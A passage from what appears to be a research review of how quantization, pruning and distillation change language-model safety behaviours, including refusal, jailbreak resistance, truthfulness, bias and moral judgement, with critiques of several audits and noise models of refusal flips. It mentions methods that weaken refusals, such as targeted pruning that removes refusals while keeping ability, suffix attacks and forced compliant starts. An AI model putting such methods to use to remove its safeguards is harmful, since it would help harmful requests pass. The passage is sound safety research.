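None of the quantized builds lost more than about 3% of its refusals. GPTQ's poor safety scores, 84% for Llama and 87% for Qwen, come mainly from the doubtful jailbreak figures. In Qwen, slightly lower scores on plain misuse requests and XSTest also contribute.

The Minitron models are the clearest exception. They kept nearly all of Llama's MMLU score but only 41% of its refusals. Distillation may have removed refusals while preserving knowledge, but this is uncertain because von Rad and colleagues don't say whether Nvidia derived these students from the chat version of Llama or from the base model. If Nvidia used the base model, the students never had the refusals they appear to have lost. Their instruction-following scores were also less than half of Llama's, as one would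 expect without chat training. Low-Rank Clone, the other distilled model, kept 89% of its refusals, a larger share than it kept of its MMLU or instruction-following score.

The order in which safety behaviour and general ability fail also depends on how the developer compresses the model. Von Rad and colleagues repeated the 50% SparseGPT pruning of Llama with mathematics and science questions as calibration data instead of web text. The model kept 72% of its GSM8K performance, up from 48%. They did not measure refusal in this pruned model, so it could have degraded more than mathematics. Model size matters too. Pruning half the weights with Wanda left Qwen3-0.6B with 12% of its GSM8K score but Qwen3-14B with 88%. An order found in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters may not hold for much smaller or larger ones.

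### Truthfulness, social bias and moral judgement

Truthfulness mostly falls together with ability, partly because many truthfulness tests are ordinary question answering, so a model that forgets facts or misreads a passage scores as less truthful. TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions, shows a similar but less regular pattern. Llama scored 50.9% before compression, 58.8% with 4-bit AWQ and 50.6% with 50% Wanda pruning, even though this pruning more than halved its corrected MMLU score. With 2:4 pruning it scored 1.7% on TruthfulQA, so low that it can hardly have been answering the questions. Qwen fell from 69.9% to 59.1% with 50% Wanda pruning and to 41.2% with 2:4, roughly in line with its MMLU losses. The Minitron models scored only 14% and 21%, so they lost truthfulness well before exam knowledge.

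Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, fell further than accuracy on MMLU in 11 of the 17 builds. Von Rad and colleagues count BBQ as part of multilingual and cultural ability, but it also measures whether a model avoids unjustified assumptions about people. Among the quantized builds, the gap was largest in the 8-bit SmoothQuant build of Llama, which kept 93% of its MMLU score but only 51% of its BBQ score. BBQ accuracy changed little in the 4-bit AWQ builds. A fall in BBQ accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more stereotyping, since the model may instead have misread the text or chosen at random.

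The separate fairness score can't show whether safety behaviour fails before general ability, because it is unclear what counts as an improvement. Llama's 4-bit AWQ build kept 67.5% of the original model's score, and almost all of the loss comes from a test in which the model predicts people's incomes from demographic data. Von Rad and colleagues mark lower values on this test as better, but in their formula higher values raise the score. The build did as well as the original on the stereotype tests.

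Moral judgement about fairly clear cases seems to outlast general knowledge under pruning. In the 2:4 Wanda build of Llama, accuracy on ETHICS fell from 66.2% to 54.6%, and the share of clearly better actions it chose on MoralChoice fell from 99.0% to 79.6%. If we subtract the 50 points expected from guessing between two options, the build kept 28% of its ETHICS score and 60% of its MoralChoice score, compared with 7% for MMLU. Qwen kept 85% and 99%, compared with 63% for MMLU. Llama's overall ethics score fell further because it includes "awareness", which tests how well a model understands its own capabilities and people's emotions and perspectives, and which fell from 81.1% to 33.4%.

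Pruning also appears to reduce general ability proportionally more than ethics scores in two small models. In August 2026, Lin and colleagues published a benchmark of pruned and quantized models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, covering ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. With 2:4 Wanda pruning, Llama-3.1-8B's ethics score fell from 81.3% to 59.6%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell only from 83.8% to 82.2%. The benchmark did not score refusal or truthfulness and reports no general-ability results, so it can't show by itself which fails first. But von Rad and colleagues pruned the same two models in the same 2:4 pattern and found proportional losses on MMLU, a test of general ability, that were much larger than these ethics losses.

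Quantization changed these scores much less. With GPTQ at 3 bits, the average over all four dimensions fell from 64.9% to 63.3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and stayed at about 55% in Qwen2.5-3B. This differs from the losses Hong and colleagues reported at 3 bits, perhaps because the models and tests are different. Rounding to 4 bits had a larger effect in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, where AWQ lowered the ethics score from 65.7% to 57.6% and GPTQ raised it to 69.3%.

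An average over different tests can hide a large loss in one of them. When Llama was pruned with Wanda to 2:4 sparsity, its ethics score fell steeply but its fairness score doubled from 36.0% to 72.0%, so the overall score fell by only four points. The rise in fairness probably isn't a real improvement. Von Rad and colleagues saw a similar jump on a test that instructs the model to prefer one social group over another, and they attribute it to damaged models no longer following the instruction.

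Lin and colleagues also distilled Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-3B on Alpaca, and the student improved in all four dimensions. They credit the more trustworthy teacher, but they did not train a control student on the same data without a teacher. On robustness and fairness, the teacher scored lower than the student had before distillation (67.1% against 68.8%, and 28.3% against 30.0%), so copying the teacher probably doesn't explain those gains. Other researchers have found that training on harmless instructions can weaken refusal, so the improvement isn't evidence that the student became safer overall.

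### Large losses of refusal behind stable text quality

The strongest claim that refusal fails first comes from Kadadekar's audit of June 2026, which covers 45 compressed builds and six baselines for six models of 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters. The audit calls a build a "hidden danger" if text quality falls by no more than 2 points while refusals fall by at least 10. Nine builds meet this definition, and their refusals fell by 12 to 68 points.

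Kadadekar measures quality mainly with BERTScore, which compares a reply with a reference answer by how similar their words are in meaning. The secondary measures are ROUGE-L, which counts shared sequences of words, and a coherence score. None of these measures tests whether a build can still reason. Kadadekar also ran MMLU but left it out of the rule.

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), a longer account of the same data, shows that the size of the losses depends on how refusals are counted. The published figures come from a search for refusal phrases. The table compares them with a language model's judgments for the seven entries where the report lists both. All figures are changes in points.

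| Model | Build | BERTScore | Refusals, phrase search | Refusals, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| | Q3_K_S (GGUF) | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K (GGUF) | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 |

The two GGUF builds lose only 3.6 points by the judge's count, well short of the 10 the rule requires. The other two of the nine entries are AWQ and GPTQ builds of Mistral-7B, which lose 16 and 12 points by the phrase search. Mistral's figures need particular caution because the phrase search misses most of the model's refusals. In the 8-bit GGUF baseline, it found refusals in 24% of replies, while the judge found them in 91%.

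The seven AWQ and GPTQ entries have a different weakness. Banterhearts ran them in the Transformers library, but ran the baselines and all the GGUF builds in Ollama, a program based on llama.cpp. This difference seems to have affected the quality scores. In Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ appeared to raise ROUGE-L by 27 points and coherence by 18. Rounding the weights is very unlikely to improve a model that much, so something else probably differed, perhaps the chat format or reply length. Such a difference could also change how often a model refuses. Banterhearts acknowledges that the software may account for part of the gap.

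All nine hidden dangers are therefore doubtful measures of how much rounding reduces refusal. The AWQ and GPTQ losses may still be partly real, and the phrase search and the judge agree closely on Llama-3.2-3B. But Kaya's AWQ build of that model complied with jailbreaks only 1.0 point more often than the original, and the 4-bit builds that von Rad and colleagues tested kept nearly all their plain refusals. Running the 16-bit originals in Transformers on the same prompts would show how much of the loss comes from rounding. Until someone does this, the audit is also only weak evidence that GGUF builds are safer than AWQ and GPTQ builds.

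Claude Sonnet 4, used as a second judge, relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the main judge, Gemma 3 12B, on 89.9% of them. This makes an error by one judge less likely, but the doubt remains because both judges labelled replies from the same unequal set-up, and no human checked the labels.

Kadadekar also reports that the relationship between quality and safety changed direction from model to model. In each of 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some of the six models and negative in others. This is close to what chance would produce. If every correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability that six models didn't all agree would be

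$$1-2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6=\tfrac{31}{32}$$

so about 35 of 36 pairings should split. The result shows that text quality is a poor guide to safety in these builds, but it isn't evidence that the two are truly opposed in some models.

The claim in Banterhearts' report that safety degrades faster than quality in 37 of 45 builds needs similar care. A build counts as "faster" when its refusal rate changes by more points, in either direction, than its BERTScore, so a build that refuses more also counts. Of the 33 "faster" builds that the report lists individually, eight refused more often than their baselines. In one of these, the 8-bit build of Llama-3.2-1B, the refusal rate rose by 0.91 points, about two replies in 220, while the BERTScore fell by 0.15. The two scales also aren't comparable, because one changed reply moves the refusal rate by almost half a point but hardly moves the BERTScore,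 which is an average of text similarity.

Kadadekar's measurements of the models' internals did not help identify the dangerous builds. The refusal direction's cosine similarity with the original stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ build, including those with the largest losses. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but the same was true of the builds that kept their refusals.

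A screening index based on the variety and length of a build's refusals worked better. It flagged all nine builds that met the rule and a tenth build that narrowly missed it, and it cleared 23 of the 45. But Kadadekar tuned the index on the same builds. The index also requires the build's replies to harmful requests, and a developer who has those can have a judge count the refusals directly.

### The order for each behaviour and method

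The table gives the most likely order of failure for the models tested so far. "First" means a compressed model usually loses a larger share of the behaviour than of general ability, and "later" means it usually loses a smaller share. The quantization column covers rounding weights to 4 bits or more.

| Behaviour | Quantization | Pruning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing plain harmful requests | no fixed order, usually small changes | later | first in some students, later in others |
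| Resisting jailbreaks | no fixed order | unsettled | often first |
| Truthfulness | about the same time | about the same time | first in the Minitron models |
| Avoiding social bias | no fixed order | no fixed order | no fixed order |
| Moral judgement in clear cases | hardly changes | later | no fixed order |

Quantization can slightly change how often a model refuses before any loss of quality is visible, but refusal rose in some of Kaya's builds and fell in others. Rounding the KV cache can cause a clearer early loss of safety behaviour, as in Yi-1.5-9B. At 2 bits, it is often not meaningful to compare which fails first, because many models can no longer write coherent text.

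Pruning gives the most consistent result for plain requests, which is that refusal does not fail before general ability. The models from which Dhoka and colleagues deleted whole blocks also kept a substantial share of their refusals but almost none of their ability in mathematics. The order may be different for jailbreaks. With general calibration data, Chhabra and Khalili's 50% Wanda pruning reduced Llama-2-7B's resistance to suffix attacks by about a sixth, while the same kind of pruning lowered a Llama 2 model's score on the ability tests that Sun and colleagues used by only about 6%. But these are separate experiments, and the ability scores include points from guessing.

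Distillation can produce the clearest cases of safety failing before general ability, because the student is learning new tasks at the same time. In Budathoki and colleagues' study, for example, Gemma-2-2B improved at the task it was learning while becoming much more compliant with harmful requests. Fine-tuning without a teacher did similar damage, so whether safety fails first seems to depend more on the training data than on the presence of a teacher.

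Whether social bias worsens before general ability depends on the model, even when the compression method is the same. With Wanda pruning at 50% sparsity, stereotyping rose before perplexity in Mistral-7B, but perplexity rose first in Gemma-2-9B. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* finds that models lose facts and abilities in a more regular order than these results show for safety behaviour.

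## What predicts which behaviours compression removes first

Abilities fail in a more regular order than safety behaviours do. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, damaged eight chat models in seven ways and found that short-answer tasks usually failed in much the same order. They did not test refusal, but they identified properties of a task that predict how early it fails, and we can ask which of these properties refusal has.

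### A shared order of failure

The eight models have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and come from five families. Wang and Bagci damaged them in seven ways, each at increasing strength. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting random weights to zero, silencing random neurons and removing random layers. The other three were the compression methods Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. They tested the models on 16 tasks with 300 questions each, ranging from naming capital cities and adding two-digit numbers to answering MMLU questions. For the main tests, they fixed their predictions and analysis scripts before collecting the data.

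After correction for guessing, the share $c$ of its original score that a task keeps follows

$$c=\exp(-n\,h)$$

where $h$ is the strength of the damage, which is the same for all tasks, and $n$ is the fragility of the task. At $h=0.5$, a task with $n=1$ keeps $e^{-0.5}=61\%$ of its corrected score and a task with $n=2$ keeps $e^{-1}=37\%$. If the original answers 80% of four-option questions correctly, these shares correspond to 58% and 45% correct. Doubling the damage to $h=1$ leaves 37% and 14% of the corrected scores. The more fragile task always fails first, however the damage came about.

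To test this, Wang and Bagci fitted $n$ separately for each combination of model and damage. Within a model, the task order under one kind of random damage had a median correlation of 0.90 with the order under another. The order under the compression methods had a correlation of 0.88 with the order under random damage. This second result is surprising because all three compression methods use calibration text to decide what to protect, which could have changed the order.

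The formula also predicts how much accuracy a build keeps. Wang and Bagci estimated $h$ from four tasks and used the values of $n$ from random damage to predict the other twelve. The median error was 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 when assuming that every task loses the same share. Values of $n$ from other model families worked almost as well. The predictions missed the 10-point target that Wang and Bagci had set in advance, but two random runs of the same damage differed by about 12 points.

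### Margin, familiarity and answer format

Wang and Bagci found that tasks failed earlier when the undamaged model had a smaller margin, meaning the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. This held in all seven models, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.73. The undamaged model's accuracy was a weaker predictor in six of the seven, so task difficulty doesn't explain the result.

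A short derivation connects the margin to the formula. Suppose damage adds a random amount $\sigma\xi$ to the margin $m$, where $\sigma$ grows with the damage. The answer survives as long as

$$m+\sigma\xi>0$$

so survival depends only on the ratio $m/\sigma$. This is compatible with $c=\exp(-nh)$ only if fragility is a power of the margin:

$$n\propto m^{-\beta}$$

The median estimate of $\beta$ was 1.95. With $\beta=2$, halving a task's margin makes it four times as fragile. At $h=0.5$, a task with $n=1$ keeps 61%, but a task with half that margin keeps only $e^{-2}\approx14\%$. This is only a rough rule, because estimates of $\beta$ ranged from 0.74 to 3.07 across models.

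The power law also predicts more loss at large margins than normally distributed noise would cause. Suppose both accounts predict a loss of 16% when the margin equals the standard deviation of the noise. At three times that margin, normal noise flips 0.1% of answers, while the power law with $\beta=2$ predicts a loss of 1.9%. This is probably because the power law describes whole tasks, and even a task with a large average margin contains some questions with small margins.

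Within a task, the second predictor is familiarity. Wang and Bagci counted how often each answer occurs in Dolma, an open collection of training text with 2.6 trillion tokens. Facts with rarer answers failed earlier, with median rank correlations of 0.42 for capitals and 0.38 for science questions. Frequency hardly mattered (0.08) when the model only had to copy a code from the prompt. For capitals, the frequency of the capital's name mattered, not the country's. This may be why Wu and colleagues, who grouped questions by subject, found that compression spared obscure facts.

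Damaged models also tend towards more common answers. When they confused one capital with another, the capital they gave had a more common name than the correct one in 62 to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

The third predictor is how much the model has to write and how exact its output must be. The table gives the median fragility of each format under compression, relative to choosing among candidate answers. The last column applies the formula to damage that leaves 90% of the score on choosing among candidate answers. JSON is a data format with fixed brackets and quotation marks.

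| Answer format | Relative fragility | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among candidates | 1 | 90% |
| Writing the answer alone | 1.4 | 86% |
| Writing it in JSON | 2.1 | 80% |
| Writing it twice, with a comma between | 6.5 | 50% |

Many of these failures are formatting errors. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the last format broke the required pattern. If a model got a question wrong in this format, it usually still answered correctly when asked for the answer alone. Wang and Bagci could not explain why writing an answer twice is more fragile than JSON, which has more symbols to get right.

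### Where the order breaks down

The most important failure for safety research is that models did not lose abilities in a consistent order under GPTQ, the only quantization method in the main tests. Within each model, the order matched the one under random damage, but the median correlation between two models was 0.10, compared with 0.92 for Wanda and 0.93 for SparseGPT. Only six pairs of models had enough data for the GPTQ comparison, so the true correlation is uncertain. Still, the order in which one model loses abilities under GPTQ may be a poor guide to the order in another.

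The order also doesn't hold for long answers. Wang and Bagci tested four models on mathematics with written reasoning, programming, instruction following and function calling. Only 10 of the 16 task-model pairs kept roughly the same position in the order under noise and Wanda, fewer than the 12 they had required. Mathematics became relatively more fragile under Wanda in three of the four models.

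The location of the damage may matter too. Removing a run of late layers from Qwen2.5-7B made behaviours fail in an order unrelated to the one under noise (correlation −0.04). Only three models could be tested this way, but the result suggests that the shared order applies to damage that is spread across the network. Pruning aimed at refusal is an exception. Wei and colleagues used it to remove most of a model's refusals while leaving its general ability largely intact.

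Compression's effect on individual questions is much harder to predict than its effect on whole tasks. A question's survival under one kind of random damage correlated only weakly with its survival under another (median 0.26), and repeating the same damage with a different random seed gave little better agreement. Combining many damaged copies gave better predictions. For capitals and science questions, a fact's survival across all the random damage predicted whether compression would remove it, with median correlations of 0.58 to 0.71, compared with only 0.09 to 0.13 for the individual fact's margin.

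Safety appears only in the paper's review of 20 earlier studies. Wang and Bagci note that some safety dimensions in *Decoding Compressed Trust* improved and others worsened. They also judge that the main safety loss reported in *Q-resafe* is smaller in a like-for-like comparison. Neither comment shows where refusal falls in the order in which compression removes behaviours.

### How compression changes a margin

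Several researchers have tried to predict flips directly from margins. Their accounts differ in what they think compression does to the margin, and a single equation covers them:

$$m'=a\,m+b+\varepsilon$$

Here $m$ is the margin in the original model and $m'$ is the margin in the build. The factor $a$ shrinks or stretches all margins, the offset $b$ moves them all in one direction, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. For refusal, a positive margin means that the model refuses.

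Shrinkage alone cannot flip a decision, because multiplying the margin by a positive number never changes its sign. An offset flips decisions in one direction only. With $a=0.8$ and $b=-0.3$, a weak refusal with a margin of 0.3 moves to −0.06 and becomes compliance, while a firm refusal with a margin of 2 moves to 1.3 and remains a refusal. No compliant reply becomes a refusal. Noise flips decisions in both directions. Shrinkage reduces the margin, so a smaller offset or less noise is enough to flip a decision.

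Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied 16 language models. Kaya reports that they concluded quantization shrinks margins rather than just adding random noise. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a straight line they fitted, usually with a slope below one, predicted how many decisions would flip. Bellam and Kim similarly found, in *What Causes a Disparate Impact in a Quantized Model?*, that quantization makes a network's output scores vary less.

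But shrinkage isn't universal. *Sirius-Tiamat* tested a small model that makes decisions in one pass instead of writing text. Rounding mainly pushed this model's decisions in one direction. The slope stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, while the offset went from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits and the noise grew.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested the pure-noise account on reward models, which score replies and help train chat models. Under this account, the probability that rounding flips a model's choice between two replies should be $\Phi(-|m|/\sigma)$, the formula Xu and colleagues used for refusal. Here $m$ is the margin, the difference between the two replies' scores, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the change that rounding makes to the margin. In a 1-billion-parameter reward model, 4-bit rounding flipped 119 of 2,985 decisions, 60 for the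 worse and 59 for the better. Across all 30 combinations of reward model and quantizer, 89 to 100% of flips occurred where the margin was below $2\sigma$. The share of decisions within this range fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% at 8 billion, which helps explain why small models flip more.

The formula predicted somewhat too many flips for reward models, but sometimes far too few for chat models acting as judges. For Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted a flip rate of 24%, but the actual rate was 38% because decisions flipped even at margins of 3 to 5 $\sigma$. Razan and Shivam's noise model for refusal also predicted too few flips. A large margin may therefore protect a chat model's decision less than a simple noise model would predict.

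When compression changes a model's decision, the model usually switches to the option it previously ranked second. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) examined quantized agents that call software tools and found that quantization made existing mistakes more frequent. Only 0.18% of the quantized agents' failures were new, and the distribution of their failures correlated at 0.97 with that of the original agents.

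### Rare cases and fragile inputs

The idea that compression removes rare cases first comes from image recognition. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues found that compressed classifiers lose accuracy on rare and atypical examples first, even when average accuracy hardly changes. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), a follow-up by Hooker and colleagues, connects these losses to features under-represented in the training data.

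Compression doesn't always harm language models most on rare cases. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, rounded the weights of four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits and measured how much worse each then predicted 10,000 web documents. Predictions worsened only slightly for the documents that the original models had predicted worst, which the researchers treat as rare cases. They worsened much more for many documents that the original models had predicted well.

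These results don't necessarily contradict Wang and Bagci's. Wang and Bagci tested only whether the compressed model still gave the right answer on facts the original model knew. Chang and colleagues included text that the original model had never predicted well, so its predictions there had less room to get worse. Compression can therefore remove a model's rarest knowledge first and still do most of its new damage on ordinary text.

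Different quantization methods damaged largely the same documents, with an average correlation of 0.82 across 50 pairs of methods. Chang and colleagues trace this to the original model's activations. The model rescales its activations before each block, and the vulnerable documents then have larger inputs to the next set of weights. A rounding error of 0.034 in a weight changes the output by 0.17 if the input is 5 and by 0.34 if it is 10. These errors build up from layer to layer. In a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model at 3 bits, perplexity on the worst-affected documents rose from 5.60 to 8.67, and restoring the last seven layers to 16 bits lowered it only to 8.05.

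If the same holds for chat prompts, some requests should be at risk whatever the compression method. But we still could not predict whether a refusal rate would rise or fall. Chang and colleagues measured the size of the damage to each document, whereas refusal rates rose in some of Kaya's builds of a single model and fell in others.

### What the predictors imply for refusal

No published study seems to have tested all three predictors on refusal, so applying them to it is an inference. Judging by answer format, refusal should survive compression better than multi-step mathematics, because many wordings count as a refusal. Familiarity is a less useful predictor here because refusal phrases and compliant openings are both common in chat training, and a damaged model could drift towards either.

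The margin should be large for plain harmful requests, which resemble the examples developers use to train refusal. Disguised harmful requests and harmless questions that sound dangerous should lie closer to the boundary, because each mixes features of harmful and harmless prompts.

Noise would then affect these prompts differently. Suppose the margins in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and rounding adds noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The table uses invented averages and rounded percentages.

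| Prompt | Average margin | Refused before | Refused after | Flips to compliance | Flips to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 2 | 97.7% | 96.3% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Disguised harmful request | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Harmless look-alike | −1 | 15.9% | 18.6% | 3.5% | 6.1% |

Responses to disguised requests flip between refusal and compliance most often, but flips in the two directions cancel out. Responses to plain requests rarely flip, and those that do mostly flip towards compliance, because nearly all of them start as refusals. Compliance with plain requests therefore rises from 2.3% to 3.7%, even though the noise favours neither refusal nor compliance. Noise pulls every rate towards 50%, so a small loss of refusals is not by itself evidence that compression selectively affects safety behaviour.

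Kaya's results for Qwen2.5-3B fit the prediction about margins well. They cover the same 562 plain requests with and without a forced start. Without the forced start, the original and the 4-bit build complied so rarely that at most 33 labels (6%) can have changed. After eight forced tokens of a compliant reply, which should shrink the margin, 101 labels (18%) changed.

Refusals of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones also partly fit the prediction. The small models that Abbas and colleagues tested refused an average of 18.6% of XSTest's safe prompts at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits, but individual models changed far more. The refusal rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Unbiased noise would not produce a fall that large from a rate below 50%, so some quantized models must also have a systematic bias. No model changed significantly at 8 bits.

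The evidence from pruning is mixed. In Chhabra and Khalili's tests of Llama-2-7B, Wanda with general calibration data mainly weakened resistance to suffix attacks, whereas magnitude pruning did more damage to refusals of plain requests. But before pruning, the suffixes made the model slightly less compliant, so they may not have moved requests closer to the boundary between refusal and compliance.

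A clearer exception is Li and colleagues' 4-bit build of Phi-3.5-mini, where the label changed on 22 of 100 plain harmful requests, far more than large margins would predict. Their keyword detector may have caused some of these changes. The model's margins on plain requests may also have been smaller than its refusal rate suggested.

Very low precision should overcome even large margins. In Ferrara's version of the noise model, each bit removed doubles the noise. A refusal with a margin of six standard deviations at 4 bits would have a margin of only 1.5 at 2 bits, and about 7% of such refusals would flip. In practice, many models break down altogether at 2 bits, and some then refuse harmless requests while complying with harmful ones. The noise model doesn't cover that kind of failure, or distillation, because further training can push all margins in the same direction.

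Wang and Bagci's work suggests a better test, in which researchers could make many randomly damaged copies of a chat model, record which refusals survive, and use the results to predict which refusals real compressed builds will lose first. They should include plain, disguised and harmless prompts, and fix the predicted order of loss before testing the real builds. The test would probably be better at identifying vulnerable prompts than at predicting whether a build will refuse more or less overall, since refusal rose in some of Kaya's random builds and fell in others.

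### Does survival show a preference for simple values?

Compression experiments might show which values a model would learn if it had less room to store them. A compressed model has fewer bits, and a disposition with a short description should take fewer bits to store. On this argument, "never help with weapons" should outlast a rule with many exceptions. If training also favours short descriptions, the dispositions that survive compression would show what kind of values training tends to produce.

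Damaging a trained network is different from training a small one. Quantization and pruning disturb a solution that a large network has already found and give the network little chance to reorganise it. A network with limited capacity from the start might find a different solution, and might store an important exception while leaving out something else. Wang and Bagci found that the order of failure in Qwen2.5-32B correlated at 0.90 with the order in smaller Qwen models, but they damaged all of these models after training, so the result doesn't show that limited capacity during training has the same effect.

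To test whether pruning first removes the behaviours that small models fail to learn, researchers could train small and large models on the same data, then prune the large ones to the size of the small ones. If it does, the damage from pruning would be a useful guide to what models learn when their capacity is limited. Researchers could also use saved copies from different stages of training to check whether the behaviours models learned last are the first to be lost.

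A behaviour can also be robust without having a short description. A model has to memorise the world's capitals one by one because they follow no simple rule, yet the capitals of well-known countries were among the most robust knowledge in Wang and Bagci's tests. Adding four numbers follows almost the same rule as adding two, but each extra number made the task more fragile.

Repetition is one way in which a complicated behaviour could become robust. Suppose a behaviour depends on $k$ weights that each add 1 to its margin, and rounding gives each an independent error with standard deviation $s$. The margin is $k$ and the noise is $s\sqrt{k}$, so their ratio is

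$$\frac{k}{s\sqrt{k}}=\frac{\sqrt{k}}{s}$$

With $s=0.5$, a behaviour that depends on one weight has a ratio of 2 and flips about 2% of the time, while one that depends on 16 weights has a ratio of 8 and almost never flips. So a memorised exception stored in 16 weights would outlast a simple rule stored in one.

To isolate the effect of simplicity, an experiment would have to teach a model two rules that differ in length but have the same margin, frequency and answer format. For example, one rule could be to refuse all questions about a fictional substance, and the other to refuse only questions that combine certain purposes and quantities. If the shorter rule still survived compression better, its simplicity would be a plausible cause.

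Finally, losing a fine distinction is different from adopting a simpler value. For example, a model might condemn lying except to protect somebody, and approve of 18 out of 20 protective lies before compression. If compression blurs the exception, the model might approve of about 10 and give different answers when the question is reworded. If the compressed model has instead come to condemn all lying, it should reject nearly all 20, even when the question is reworded, and apply the same rule to new cases.

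Even a consistent answer doesn't prove that the model has adopted the simpler rule, because damaged models drift towards familiar answers, and "lying is wrong" may be the most common reply in the training text. Researchers would also need to check whether the model follows the simpler rule when choosing actions, and whether reminding it of the exception restores its old judgement. If a brief reminder is enough, the model has probably kept the more complex value but become worse at applying it.

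Published results mostly fit blurred distinctions or shifted thresholds. Gemma-2-9B's answers to ambiguous bias questions fell to chance level at 70% sparsity, which suggests a blurred distinction. Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B became more likely to refuse jailbreak-style prompts in general, which looks more like a lower threshold for refusal than a new value. Mistral-7B at 50% sparsity is the best candidate for a simpler rule, because it chose stereotyped answers well above chance. To find out, researchers would have to test whether the same preference also governs its free-text answers and its decisions about people.
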